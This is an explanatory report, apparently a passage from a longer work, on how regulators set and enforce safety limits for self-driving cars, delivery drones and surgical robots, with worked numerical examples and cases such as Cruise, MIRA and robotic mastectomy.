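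The technical standard ISO 21448 offers a way to think about what such a list omits. It deals with dangers that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but cannot see through spray. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for a pedestrian in daylight, and tests confirm it | Engineers know that the car misses dark clothing in heavy rain |
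| Unknown | The car would cope with a loose horse, but nobody has checked | The car would mistake someone carrying a mattress for a sign, and nobody has noticed |

Developers can deal with known dangers by fixing the car or restricting where it drives, but they have to find unknown dangers before they can deal with them. Statisticians can estimate how often new kinds of situations will turn up. If testers have logged a million encounters, and 200 kinds of encounter occurred only once, then roughly one future encounter in 5,000 will be of a kind they have not seen. This estimate does not measure how dangerous those encounters will be.

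### Combinations nobody listed

The number of combinations of driving conditions quickly becomes too large to test. With 30 conditions, such as low sun, roadworks or a wet road, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. A manufacturer could test every pair and still miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet road and a white trailer are all present.

The Commission partly addresses this by saying that the values in critical scenarios should not be limited to those already in databases. Ciuffo and colleagues accept that nobody can test every combination, but propose that manufacturers analyse the risk of every scenario they generate, even those they end up labelling "implausible" or "not serious". This would leave a record of what the manufacturer dismissed, which an authority could question before approval and investigators could consult after a crash. The analysis would not by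 itself find the dangerous combination.

### Tuning a car to the test

Manufacturers can prepare for published tests, which is harmless unless a car learns to recognise, say, a test dummy crossing at exactly 5 km/h instead of learning to handle a situation at every speed. The EU and UN rules therefore make the requirements public but let the authority or its testing body choose the exact speeds, positions and road curves. The tests must include some cut-ins where a crash is unavoidable, so that testers can see what the car does. Under the UN rule, the testing body also chooses the route and time of day for a drive on public roads. The EU rule requires dummies to resemble real road users in the ways that affect sensor readings.

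Surprise tests are good at exposing crude tuning. If a car fails in 30% of possible combinations, ten tests chosen at random have a 97% chance of catching the problem. They are much worse at finding rare faults. If the car fails in 1% of combinations, even 50 tests will miss the problem 61% of the time. The EU rule does not require authorities to keep their choices secret, and if an authority used the same combinations for every applicant, the tests would soon stop being a surprise.

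### Simulators that do not match reality

There are too many scenarios to stage them all with real cars, and some are too dangerous, so manufacturers run most of them in simulation, where small errors can change a result. Suppose a simulator assumes braking of 6 m/s², but worn tyres give the real car only 5.5 m/s². For a cut-in at a speed difference of 60 km/h, the time needed to avoid a crash rises from 1.64 to 1.77 seconds. If the time to collision is 1.70 seconds, the simulated car avoids the crash, but the real car hits the other vehicle at a speed difference of about 12 km/h. Errors in simulating sensor data are harder to spot.

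European Commission rules require the approval authority to carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, so a car cannot be approved on simulation alone. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must compare the simulated results with real tests, find out which inputs affect the results most, estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins where needed. In the braking example, the manufacturer would also run the simulation with the weakest brakes and tyres the car is likely to have. The authority reviews this evidence and may run physical tests of its own.

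These checks have two weaknesses. First, manufacturers depend on simulation most in scenarios that are unsafe to stage, where it is harder to compare the simulator with reality. The regulation calls for enough comparisons to show that the simulator will behave the same way outside the tested range, but they cannot fully prove this. Second, the regulation bars the authority from overriding the manufacturer's judgement of whether the simulation team is competent.

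### Updating the list

No list of scenarios is complete at approval, so regulators expect it to grow. EU manufacturers must report newly discovered safety-relevant scenarios every year, or within a month if they have had to change the car to remove an unreasonable risk. *UN R157* (2026), a proposal from the international carmakers' association OICA, would have approval authorities upload details of corrective action to a shared database within 14 days.

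Updating the list also changes what counts as a failure. A new kind of crash may be unforeseeable the first time, but it becomes foreseeable once engineers have studied it. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association expects the range of foreseeable and preventable crashes to widen as experience accumulates. How quickly it widens depends on who learns of the first crash. Under the EU rule, manufacturers' reports go to the authorities and the Commission, but no one is required to pass them on to other manufacturers, whose cars might have the same flaw.

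## Limits on where and how a machine may operate

No list of test scenarios can cover every situation on every road, so regulators also limit the situations a machine may face. A shuttle that never drives in snow, for example, doesn't need to be tested in snow. These limits work only if they are stated precisely and the machine can detect when it is about to cross one and respond safely.

### Design, permission and physical ability

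Under European Commission rules, a system's operational design domain, or the conditions in which it is designed to work, can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road.

The domain is the set of conditions the software was designed for, which can differ from what the vehicle can physically do and from what the law permits. A hypothetical shuttle might have a motor powerful enough to climb a snowy mountain road at 90 km/h, but software designed only for dry streets in one town at up to 40 km/h. The town has licensed it for a single route between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. If snow falls at noon, the shuttle is outside its domain even though its license still allows it to run. At 9 p.m. on a dry evening, it could drive the route within its domain, but it would be breaking the terms of its license.

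Under EU law, the manufacturer sets a driverless vehicle's operating domain and an approval authority assesses the system within it. Member states keep the right to regulate where and how these vehicles operate, so a robotaxi with EU approval could be barred from a particular city.

The manufacturer writes the domain, so it describes what the engineers intended, and the authority still needs evidence that the car can handle all the conditions it covers. Vague wording such as "light rain" makes that evidence harder to gather. A limit of "up to 2.5 millimetres an hour" is more useful because a tester can reproduce it and a sensor can measure it.

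### What happens at the boundary

EU rules require the car to recognise rain, snow, fog, the time of day, light level, lane markings, road type and, where it matters, its location. A clock can provide the time and a satellite receiver the location. Fog is harder to recognise because it degrades the cameras that have to detect it.

The car must check the conditions before it starts driving itself, respond if one of them stops holding, and anticipate when it is about to leave its domain. When it reaches the boundary, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition, a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". It should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 50 km/h takes 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The car must signal what it is doing and stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the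 road. It may set off again only when its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre has gone.

Stopping is the last resort, and the rules let a manufacturer plan milder responses, such as lowering the top speed as the rain gets heavier.

### How narrow is too narrow

A narrower domain usually makes the machine safer, but it doesn't always make the public safer, because people still have to travel when the machine is parked. Suppose a city's residents make 10 million car trips a year, and a robotaxi fleet could take over any of them:

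| Conditions | Trips | Injuries with human drivers | Injuries with robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 6 million | 30 | 12 |
| Dry, night | 2.5 million | 25 | 10 |
| Rain | 1.3 million | 10 | 13 |
| Snow | 0.2 million | 3 | 20 |

If human drivers make every trip the robotaxis cannot, the choice of domain has these results:

| Robotaxi domain | Share of trips served | Injuries on all trips |
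|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 68 |
| Dry daylight only | 60% | 50 |
| Dry weather, day and night | 85% | 35 |
| Everything except snow | 98% | 38 |
| All weather | 100% | 55 |

Allowing only daylight driving looks cautious but leads to 15 more injuries than allowing night driving as well. Also allowing driving in rain would cause three more injuries but serve another 1.3 million trips, so a regulator could reasonably permit or forbid it. Adding snow would clearly be a mistake. These figures are invented, and a real regulator would not know the injury rates in advance, which is the usual reason for starting with a narrow domain.

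Restricting a self-driving car service to part of a city excludes a larger share of trips than of destinations. If the service area contains 40% of the places people travel to and from, and trips start and end at random, only 16% of trips begin and end inside it. A service that also stops for rain may be so unreliable that its customers keep their cars. The fleet can then have an excellent safety record but barely reduce the number of people hurt in crashes in the city.

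### Parking garages

The EU has relaxed its limits most where the domain is narrowest. Since 2022 it has allowed driverless vehicles for three uses: carrying people or goods within a set area, carrying them along a fixed route, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. Manufacturers could skip some of the usual vehicle requirements, but only for up to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year, the small-series cap. In March 2026 the European Commission lifted that cap, but only for valet parking.

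A cap on the number of vehicles limits the harm from a fault that nobody has found yet, although it doesn't make any single vehicle safer. If such a fault injured one person a year for every 1,000 vehicles, a fleet of 1,500 would injure one or two people a year and a fleet of 300,000 would injure 300. Removing the cap therefore requires more confidence in each vehicle's safety, and the Commission added requirements to provide it.

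The car may not exceed 30 km/h while parking itself, and the manufacturer must set a lower limit if the garage requires one. The system must also avoid colliding with anyone or anything ahead that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. The formula used to excuse some crashes on ordinary roads does not apply.

The ban on collisions is probably the stricter limit. A car that brakes as the Commission assumes for cut-ins needs 7.9 metres to stop from 30 km/h. If a child could step out from between parked cars three metres ahead, the car could be going no faster than about 17 km/h to stop in time. Manufacturers can meet such an absolute standard only because parking is slow. At ordinary road speeds, a ban on all such collisions would keep the car off most streets.

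The extra tests place an object in the car's path behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in the middle of a parking space. Testers use the "smallest relevant object", the rules' term for the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies that size, so a car tested with a dummy of a standing child might still miss a crawling toddler. The approval authority sets the pass mark and can ask for more scenarios, so it can correct this weakness if it notices it.

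Under the rules for valet parking, a damaged car must stop at once. A car that only appears to have left the garage because of a brief positioning error may carry on once it has confirmed where it is. The manufacturer is solely responsible for compliance, even if another company runs the garage.

### American drone permits

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed limiting drones by how many people they could endanger. Its draft rule, Part 108, covers flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. Operators currently need a waiver or exemption for such flights, according to a February 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Delivery companies will keep flying under Part 135, the rules for small air carriers, until the FAA finalizes the new rule and finishes the preparatory work.

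FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two kinds of authorisation under the proposal. A permit would cover lower-risk flights, and the agency could issue it promptly. A certificate would cover larger or riskier operations, after a thorough review, and would require the company to run a safety management system and a training programme. Under either one, drones could fly no higher than 400 feet, only in areas the agency had approved, and not over large open-air crowds.

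DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the proposed permit limits. The population density categories run from 1 (remote land) to 5 (the centres of major cities).

| Use | Maximum weight | Drones active at once | Highest density category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 lb (25 kg) | 100 | 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 lb (50 kg) | 25 | 3 |
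| Demonstrations | 110 lb (50 kg) | 50 | 2 |
| Agriculture | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | 10 | 1 |
| Recreation | 55 lb (25 kg) | 1 | 3 |

A crop-spraying drone may weigh 24 times as much as a delivery drone because it flies over very few people. Category 3 includes suburbs, where the agency expects permit holders to make most of their deliveries. With a certificate, a delivery drone could weigh up to 110 pounds and fly over areas in every category, including city centres, according to Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication.

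The limit on fleet size also restrains total deaths, unlike the European target per flight hour. A hundred drones that each flew ten hours a day and only just met that target would kill someone on the ground about once every three years. But the limit applies to each operator, so two companies with 100 drones each could both hold permits to fly over the same suburb if the agency approved both areas.

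The FAA's Part 108 rule was not yet final on 3 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House had been reviewing the final version since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. An earlier deadline, which DLA Piper traced to an executive order, had passed in April. Until the FAA publishes the text, nobody outside government can say which of the 2025 limits have changed.

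The most likely candidate is right of way. The 2025 proposal would make drones give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position electronically. Other crewed aircraft would have to give way to drones unless they were taking off or landing, in the busier classes of controlled airspace, or over city centres. More than half of about 3,100 comments discussed this, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened the consultation on it. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) records the main objections. Many commenters doubted that pilots could in practice yield to drones. Others said that equipment for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position, which the proposal would require in the busiest places, was prohibitively expensive and unproven.

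A smaller group thought drone companies should bear more of the burden of fitting into the airspace. They have a point, since a drone that can detect only aircraft that broadcast their position is safe only where every aircraft does so. The proposal would create such airspace partly by putting a new duty on pilots who already fly there.

### Stages of permission in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for each stage, first for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, then for testing them without one, and then for deploying them commercially. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. To get the DMV's deployment permit, a company must state the car's operational design domain and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside that domain.

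California quickly relaxed its limits on Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In 2021 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let Cruise deploy cars on some San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

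On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it footage that ended before the car tried to pull over, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, but it soon halted its driverless cars in other states too. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

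The car's operating domain did not protect the pedestrian, because the crash happened on an ordinary city street where the car was designed to drive. The car also pulled over to try to reach a safer stopping place, which is the purpose of a minimal risk manoeuvre, but in this case it should have stayed where it was.

Because the permits were separate, the DMV could respond proportionately by sending Cruise back to testing with safety drivers rather than banning it altogether. But any such decision depends on knowing what happened. A regulator who had seen only the initial impact might have concluded that a human driver started the crash and that a careful driver in the Cruise car's position could not have avoided it.

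### When conditions change mid-journey

Suppose snow starts falling while a car designed for dry roads is crossing a long bridge with no hard shoulder. Stopping there risks a rear-end collision. Driving the remaining 500 metres at 20 km/h would keep the car outside its approved domain for a minute and a half. The EU's requirement to stop in the safest possible place seems to favour driving on, and if so, the car has to cope briefly with snow. A sensible manufacturer would therefore declare a domain somewhat narrower than the car can handle, and would stop sending cars out when snow was forecast.

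Weather also affects a whole fleet at once, and a power cut can too. In December 2025 a blackout knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the road. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge in these requests caused delays. Dozens of stopped cars can close a district to traffic just when the emergency services are busiest, a risk that an authority will miss if it tests one car at a time.

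### A safe stop that blocks an ambulance

The EU definition of a minimal risk condition mentions only the risk of a crash. A car that stops in a narrow street with its hazard lights on may meet this definition even if it blocks an ambulance. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire department reported that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise denied that its cars had blocked the way.

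How often this happens depends heavily on how long cars stay stopped. If a fleet makes 1,000 ten-minute stops a year in live lanes, on streets where an emergency vehicle passes every five hours, about 33 emergency vehicles a year will meet a stopped car. If each stop lasts two minutes, the number falls to about seven.

EU rules do little to shorten these stops. A remote operator may not drive the car and can only ask it to move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, clearing 100 metres of single-lane street takes a minute, not counting the time it takes someone to notice the problem. A 2024 California law is meant to prevent such encounters by letting emergency officials tell fleets to leave or avoid an area. A better definition of the minimal risk condition would also count the harm a stopped car does to people who never come near it.

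### Widening without fresh evidence

Companies usually widen a machine's operating domain in small steps. A car approved for 40 km/h might move to 50, then 60, 70 and 80. Together, these steps increase the distance the car needs to stop from 13 metres to 47 under the Commission's braking assumptions, so its sensors must recognise a pedestrian more than three times as far away. Good results at 40 km/h are poor evidence that the sensors can do this.

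A fleet's average crash rate can hide a much higher rate in one area. Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles, including 100,000 in a newly approved hilly district where it crashes five times as often as elsewhere. Its overall crash rate will be only 4% higher than if the district were as safe as the other areas, so the company can truthfully report that its record has barely changed.

The remedy is to count miles and crashes separately for each new set of conditions, though this is slow. By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the rate in those conditions is probably below 30 per million miles, about eight times Waymo's average benchmark for human drivers. Ruling out a rate worse than the benchmark would take about 800,000 such miles. A regulator who required that before every extension would stop most extensions, since the company cannot collect the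 miles without driving there. Under California's stages, the company can instead return to safety drivers in the new district, then run a few cars without them, and expand only when the local record supports it.

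## Weighing benefit against risk for surgical robots

The manufacturer of a surgical robot must name the operations and patients the robot is meant for (its "indications for use") and may promote it only for those. But American surgeons may use an authorised robot for other operations if they judge it best for the patient, because the FDA regulates devices and leaves the practice of medicine to doctors. Surgeons who do so usually break no rule, unlike a robotaxi company that operates outside the area its permit allows.

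Neither the FDA nor the EU sets a maximum death or injury rate for surgical robots. This is partly because the patient both bears the risk and receives the benefit, and can refuse the operation, and partly because the alternatives differ so much between patients. Suppose a robotic operation kills two patients in 100. It would be the best option for people with a disease that kills 30 in 100 if untreated and four in 100 with open surgery, but far too dangerous for people with a painless hernia. A limit of 1% would deny the first group their best treatment, while a limit of 3% would allow the operation for the second.

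It is also hard to tell how much of the risk comes from the robot and how much from the disease, the anaesthetic and the surgeon. Congress therefore told the FDA to consider a device as doctors would use it under its label, and to weigh its probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness.

### The American routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). Heather Agler, a deputy director of the FDA office that covers surgical devices, summarised the main routes in a presentation to military medical researchers, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026):

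| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II, when a comparable device is already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device, called the predicate |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, but no predicate exists | That general rules and any "special controls" written for this type of device give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
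| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III | Safety and effectiveness, normally from the device's own clinical trials |
| Humanitarian device exemption | Conditions affecting up to 8,000 Americans a year | That the probable benefit outweighs the risk |

The 510(k) route compares a device with a predicate. To be substantially equivalent, the device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technology or a different one that is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety. Reviewers weigh benefit against risk most openly in the other routes, but the FDA also does so in a 510(k) when the new technology is riskier than the old one in some respects and better in others.

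A De Novo decision creates a new type of device, and later manufacturers can use the first one as a predicate if they meet the same special controls. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft paper by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues for a surgeons' society, gives examples of both the 510(k) and De Novo routes. Moon Surgical's Maestro, which holds and moves the camera during keyhole surgery, was cleared through 510(k). Two robots with no clear predicate, Virtual Incision's MIRA and CMR Surgical's Versius, were authorized through De Novo. Full approval is rare for surgical tools that use AI.

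### What the FDA weighs

The FDA explains how it weighs benefit and risk for PMA and De Novo decisions in guidance titled *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations*. Applied to a surgical robot, the factors are roughly these:

| Factor | What a reviewer would ask |
|---|---|
| Benefit | What kind is it, how large, how likely and how long-lasting? |
| Harm | How severe, how frequent and how long-lasting are injuries from the device and the procedure? |
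| Uncertainty | Was the trial well designed, and do its results apply to other patients and surgeons? |
| Severity of the condition | What happens to patients without treatment? |
| Patient preference | Which risks would patients accept for this benefit? |
| Alternatives | How good is open or ordinary keyhole surgery? |
| Mitigation | Would training, warnings or a narrower use reduce the harm? |
| Data after approval | Can a later study settle the remaining questions? |
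| Novelty | Does the device meet a need that nothing else does? |

The guidance assigns no weights to these factors, so two reviewers could agree on every fact and still reach different decisions. Patient preferences are particularly hard to average, because some patients would accept a higher chance of a second operation in return for a smaller scar and others would not. The FDA can leave that choice to each patient by authorising the device with clear labelling, or make it for all of them by refusing.

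A regulator can accept more uncertainty at approval in exchange for a study afterwards. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, written by lawyers who represent device companies, notes that the guidance allows this when questions about effectiveness remain, but that in their experience the agency has been reluctant to do it. The FDA has since asked whether it should accept more uncertainty when it authorises generative AI devices, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

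### Criteria the manufacturer writes

A manufacturer decides what risk is acceptable before its device reaches any regulator. The international standard for this, ISO 14971, requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and compare the result with its own written criteria. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must first try to design out the hazard, then add protective measures such as an automatic stop, and only then rely on warnings and training. If the risk still fails the criteria and no practical measure would reduce it further, the manufacturer may argue that the medical benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer must also judge all the remaining risks together and keep collecting information once the device is in use.

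ISO 14971 does not specify acceptable risk levels. Two companies could both comply even if one tolerated an unintended instrument movement that causes serious injury once in 10,000 operations and the other tolerated it once in 1,000. This freedom makes sense for a standard that covers everything from thermometers to heart valves, but it means someone else has to check whether each company's criteria are reasonable.

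In the EU, notified bodies make that check, and the Medical Device Regulation gives them a stricter rule to apply. Manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible", which the regulation defines as far as they can without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. Suppose a manufacturer could stop a robot from tearing bowel by limiting its grip, but the weaker grip would force surgeons to switch from keyhole to open surgery in many operations. The regulation would not require the weaker grip if the extra open operations did more harm than the tears.

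Unlike the British ALARP rule, the EU definition does not include cost. Read literally, it would require a €1 million safety feature that prevented one bruise, as long as the feature did not make the treatment worse. But the regulation also refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a manufacturer can argue that it has done enough when its robot is as safe as the best comparable devices. The remaining risk must still be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient.

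### A De Novo decision: Virtual Incision's MIRA

In its order of 23 February 2024 for MIRA, reproduced on Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* page, the FDA turned its weighing of benefit against risk into conditions. MIRA is a miniature robot that attaches to the operating table and works through arms inside the patient's body. A surgeon controls the robot, using it to free the colon from surrounding tissue before removing part of the colon in a keyhole operation.

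The FDA identified four groups of risk (malfunctions, user error, infection and adverse tissue reactions) and matched each with measures to control it. Against user error, for example, it listed clinical and animal testing, training, usability tests, labelling and annual reports. The evidence required for this type of device includes a clinical study before authorisation, measurements of how accurately the instruments move and how much they heat tissue, and animal tests that examine organs for immediate and lasting damage. The order sets no maximum rate for any injury. The FDA concluded that the controls together gave reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

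It then attached conditions:

- The robot is only for adults at least five feet (1.52 metres) tall who weigh at least 100 pounds (45 kg).
- Virtual Incision may supply it only to hospitals that run its training programme and make sure users complete it.
- The label must state that nobody has evaluated the robot's effect on cancer outcomes such as survival and recurrence.
- The company must report complaints, injuries and changes to the device every year.
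- It must run a further clinical study after launch.

The first study had included few Black or Asian patients and few with certain bowel conditions, so the FDA told the company to recruit more of them for the further study and confirm that the robot performed no worse than it had in the first study. The company has four years from approval of the study plan to finish recruiting. Patients in these groups could therefore have MIRA operations until 2028 or later before anyone knows whether the first results apply to them.

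Comparing a robot with its own earlier record also sets a loose standard if that record is short. For instance, if none of the 30 patients in a study needed an emergency switch to open surgery, the true rate of such switches could still be nearly 10%.

Surgeons often remove part of a colon because of cancer, but under the cancer statement, MIRA's label makes no claim about survival, the result many patients care about most. The FDA judged MIRA as a tool for grasping and cutting tissue accurately, and left it to doctors and later research to determine whether patients live longer. This is reasonable if surgeons remove the same tissue whichever tool they use, but the dispute over robotic mastectomy is about whether that is safe to assume.

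### How much the robot decides

MIRA's surgeon controls it throughout, as with most surgical robots. Researchers rank robots by how much they decide and do for themselves, on a scale similar to the one for self-driving cars:

| Level of autonomy | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement; the robot may steady or limit it |
| 2. Task autonomy | The surgeon chooses a task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot performs it |
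| 3. Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan, the surgeon approves it, and the robot carries it out under supervision |
| 4. High autonomy | The robot plans and performs a procedure while a surgeon supervises |
| 5. Full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation without a surgeon |

Lee and colleagues (2024) applied this scale to American robots in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. They searched the FDA's 510(k), De Novo and device identification databases for 2015 to 2023, screened 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots. Of these, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The FDA recognised only two as using machine learning, although more manufacturers advertised it. The FDA authorised most of the robots through 510(k), and a growing number through De Novo.

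Autonomy had therefore not pushed surgical robots into the strictest regulatory route. This is less worrying because a robot's level of autonomy is a poor measure of its danger. A level 3 robot that shaves bone on a clamped leg, following an approved plan, may be safer than a level 1 robot used by a tired surgeon near a major artery. But the level does indicate which mistakes a regulator needs to study. At level 1 they are mostly the surgeon's, and training and usability tests address them, while from level 2 upwards some also come from the software.

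The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, divides the subject similarly between two publications. IEC 80601-2-77 sets safety requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment. IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report on autonomy in medical equipment generally, and it offers guidance without setting requirements that manufacturers must meet. It suggests identifying which parts of a task the machine performs: monitoring, generating options, choosing between them or carrying out the choice.

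### When software makes the cut

Agler described what the FDA hopes for and fears from devices that make decisions with little or no human intervention. The hoped-for benefits are more consistent work, fewer human errors, access to procedures where specialists are scarce, more efficient use of staff, and less fatigue. The risks are:

- The machine makes an error before anyone can interrupt it.
- The patient suffers harm such as uncontrolled bleeding.
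- Users distrust the device and reject it even when it is right.
- The device fails to adapt to unusual anatomy or a sudden change in the patient.
- Clinicians defer to the machine even when it is wrong.
- Clinicians lose track of what is happening and cannot step in properly.

Several of these weaken the usual safeguard of a surgeon who can take over. If an instrument moves at 20 millimetres a second and the surgeon needs one second to notice a mistake and stop it, the instrument travels 20 millimetres in that time. The surgeon is also likely to react more slowly after 500 uneventful operations than after five. A manufacturer has to test how well people supervise before counting supervision as a protective measure, which is why Agler put human factors testing at the top of the list of possible mitigations.

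An autonomous surgical robot can be much easier to justify where surgeons are scarce. A robot that fails in 5% of operations could be unacceptable in a city hospital, where an experienced surgeon could operate instead, but could save lives at a remote military post where patients might otherwise get no surgery. Under a common limit on failures, the robot would be allowed in both places or in neither. The FDA could instead authorise it only for places without a surgeon, but would then have to worry about a hospital using the robot to save on surgeons' salaries.

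Agler also warned manufacturers that adding autonomy can change a device's classification, so that a class II device may need premarket approval. If a company added autonomous stitching to its cleared robot, it might no longer be able to use the old version as a predicate, because the software would raise new safety questions. It is not obvious which autonomous functions would have this effect. For the Maestro, Guzman and colleagues' example, the FDA cleared software that recognises instruments and moves the camera to follow them without a command. A wrongly aimed camera blocks the surgeon's view, which is dangerous but usually reversible, whereas a wrong cut may be irreversible.

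Guzman and colleagues propose three tiers of regulation, with the highest for autonomous systems and anything that can start an irreversible action by itself. Their examples fit this idea badly, since they put MIRA and Versius, which surgeons control, in the highest tier and the Maestro in the middle one. A clearer rule would depend on whether the machine itself can start an irreversible action, and would regulate a surgeon-controlled robot for the risks of the operation.

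Research robots have already performed surgical steps autonomously on animal tissue. In 2022 Saeidi and colleagues reported that the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot had sewn together sections of bowel in live pigs. In 2025 Kim and colleagues described SRT-H, a system trained on recordings of surgery, which clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without human help. The gallbladders were outside the animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. With no failures in only eight trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% (one-sided 95% confidence bound).

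A robot that kept learning from each operation would raise a further problem, because the FDA authorises a device as it is at the time of authorisation. Researchers at King's College London want new licensing routes and monitoring standards for such robots, according to epocrates' *AI surgical robots are coming, but regulation isn't ready* (2026).

The FDA is still working out its approach. In September 2026 it published 50 pages of draft guidance on surgical robots, covering subjects such as signal delay, control of the instruments, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Industry and patient groups have asked it to limit the cybersecurity requirements and to answer questions about animal tests and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). On 2 and 3 December it held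 a public workshop, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), to gather views on the benefits and risks of robots that act autonomously or that a surgeon controls remotely.

### The dispute over robotic mastectomy

The hardest recent case involved no autonomy. On 15 December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci SP, a robot that works through a single incision, for nipple-sparing mastectomy. In this operation, a surgeon removes the breast tissue but keeps the skin and nipple. Intuitive had not changed the robot and asked only to add the operation to its label. The predicate was the same robot with the old label.

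Intuitive supported the request with a test on one cadaver and a randomised trial against open surgery:

| Result | Robot (26 patients) | Open surgery (27 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a serious complication, all needing another operation | 1 | 6 |
| Serious complications linked to the devices used | 0 | 2 |
| Nipples preserved after 42 days | 100% | 93.5% |
| Breasts with tumour at the cut edge | 0 | 1 |
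| Average mastectomy time per breast | 128 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Cancer recurrence and long-term survival | Not reported | Not reported |

In the Amy J. Reed Collaborative's *Citizen Petition* (2026), campaigners for safer devices asked the FDA on 18 February to withdraw the new indication. They argue mainly that cancer surgery is meant to control cancer, and that short-term results do not reliably predict recurrence or survival. The FDA had warned in 2019 and 2021 that nobody had established the safety of surgical robots for mastectomy. The petitioners say it removed both warnings from its website in 2024 without explanation. They also object that the agency cleared the operation while a trial it had required was still under way. One of them, Hooman Noorchashm, called the decision "either a significant regulatory error or fraud" in a statement from Northeastern University School of Law.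 The petitioners note that a former head of the FDA office that reviews devices now works for Intuitive, but they give no evidence that this affected the decision.

The FDA's earlier caution had a precedent. In 2018 Ramirez and colleagues published a randomised trial of 631 women with early cervical cancer. Surgeons had expected keyhole hysterectomy to control the cancer as well as open surgery. Three years later, 93.8% of the women who had keyhole surgery were alive, compared with 99.0% of those who had open surgery. The trial shows that an operation can look equivalent in the operating theatre and turn out worse years later. It does not show that robotic mastectomy is dangerous, because only about one in six of the keyhole operations used a robot and the breast is a very different organ.

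Supporters of the clearance can point to a randomised comparison with the standard operation, which is more than many 510(k) applicants provide. Mayo Clinic's *Evidence-based advances in breast surgery* (2026) describes the aims as better cosmetic results, healthier skin and nipples, and a better chance of restoring sensation. In a statement from the American Society of Breast Surgeons (2026), the trial surgeon Katherine Kopkash said that a more comfortable position and a better view "enables better surgeries", but that the researchers eagerly awaited long-term data. The petition also overstates its case when it says there is no evidence on cancer safety. Clear edges around the tumour are some evidence that the surgeon removed it, though they are little guide to whether cells remain elsewhere in the breast.

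The trial is too small to settle even the short-term question. If the two operations were equally safe, chance would produce a split as uneven as one patient to six about one time in ten. The women in the robot group also had smaller breasts on average, which may have made their operations easier. No one in the trial had a cup size above C, but the clearance covers adults of any size.

The trial is much less able to detect a difference in recurrence. Suppose 4% of patients have a recurrence within five years of open surgery, and robotic surgery doubles that to 8%. In a trial this small, the robot group would have no more recurrences than the open-surgery group about 39% of the time. Researchers would need roughly 550 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. The investigators will follow patients for five years, but that alone is unlikely to answer the petitioners.

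Patients therefore have to choose before anyone knows whether the robot raises, lowers or has no effect on the risk of recurrence. If the trial's complication rates are accurate, the robot spares 184 in every 1,000 women another operation. If it also doubled recurrence from 4% to 8%, 40 more women in every 1,000 would have a recurrence. Some women might accept that trade-off, but many would refuse it.

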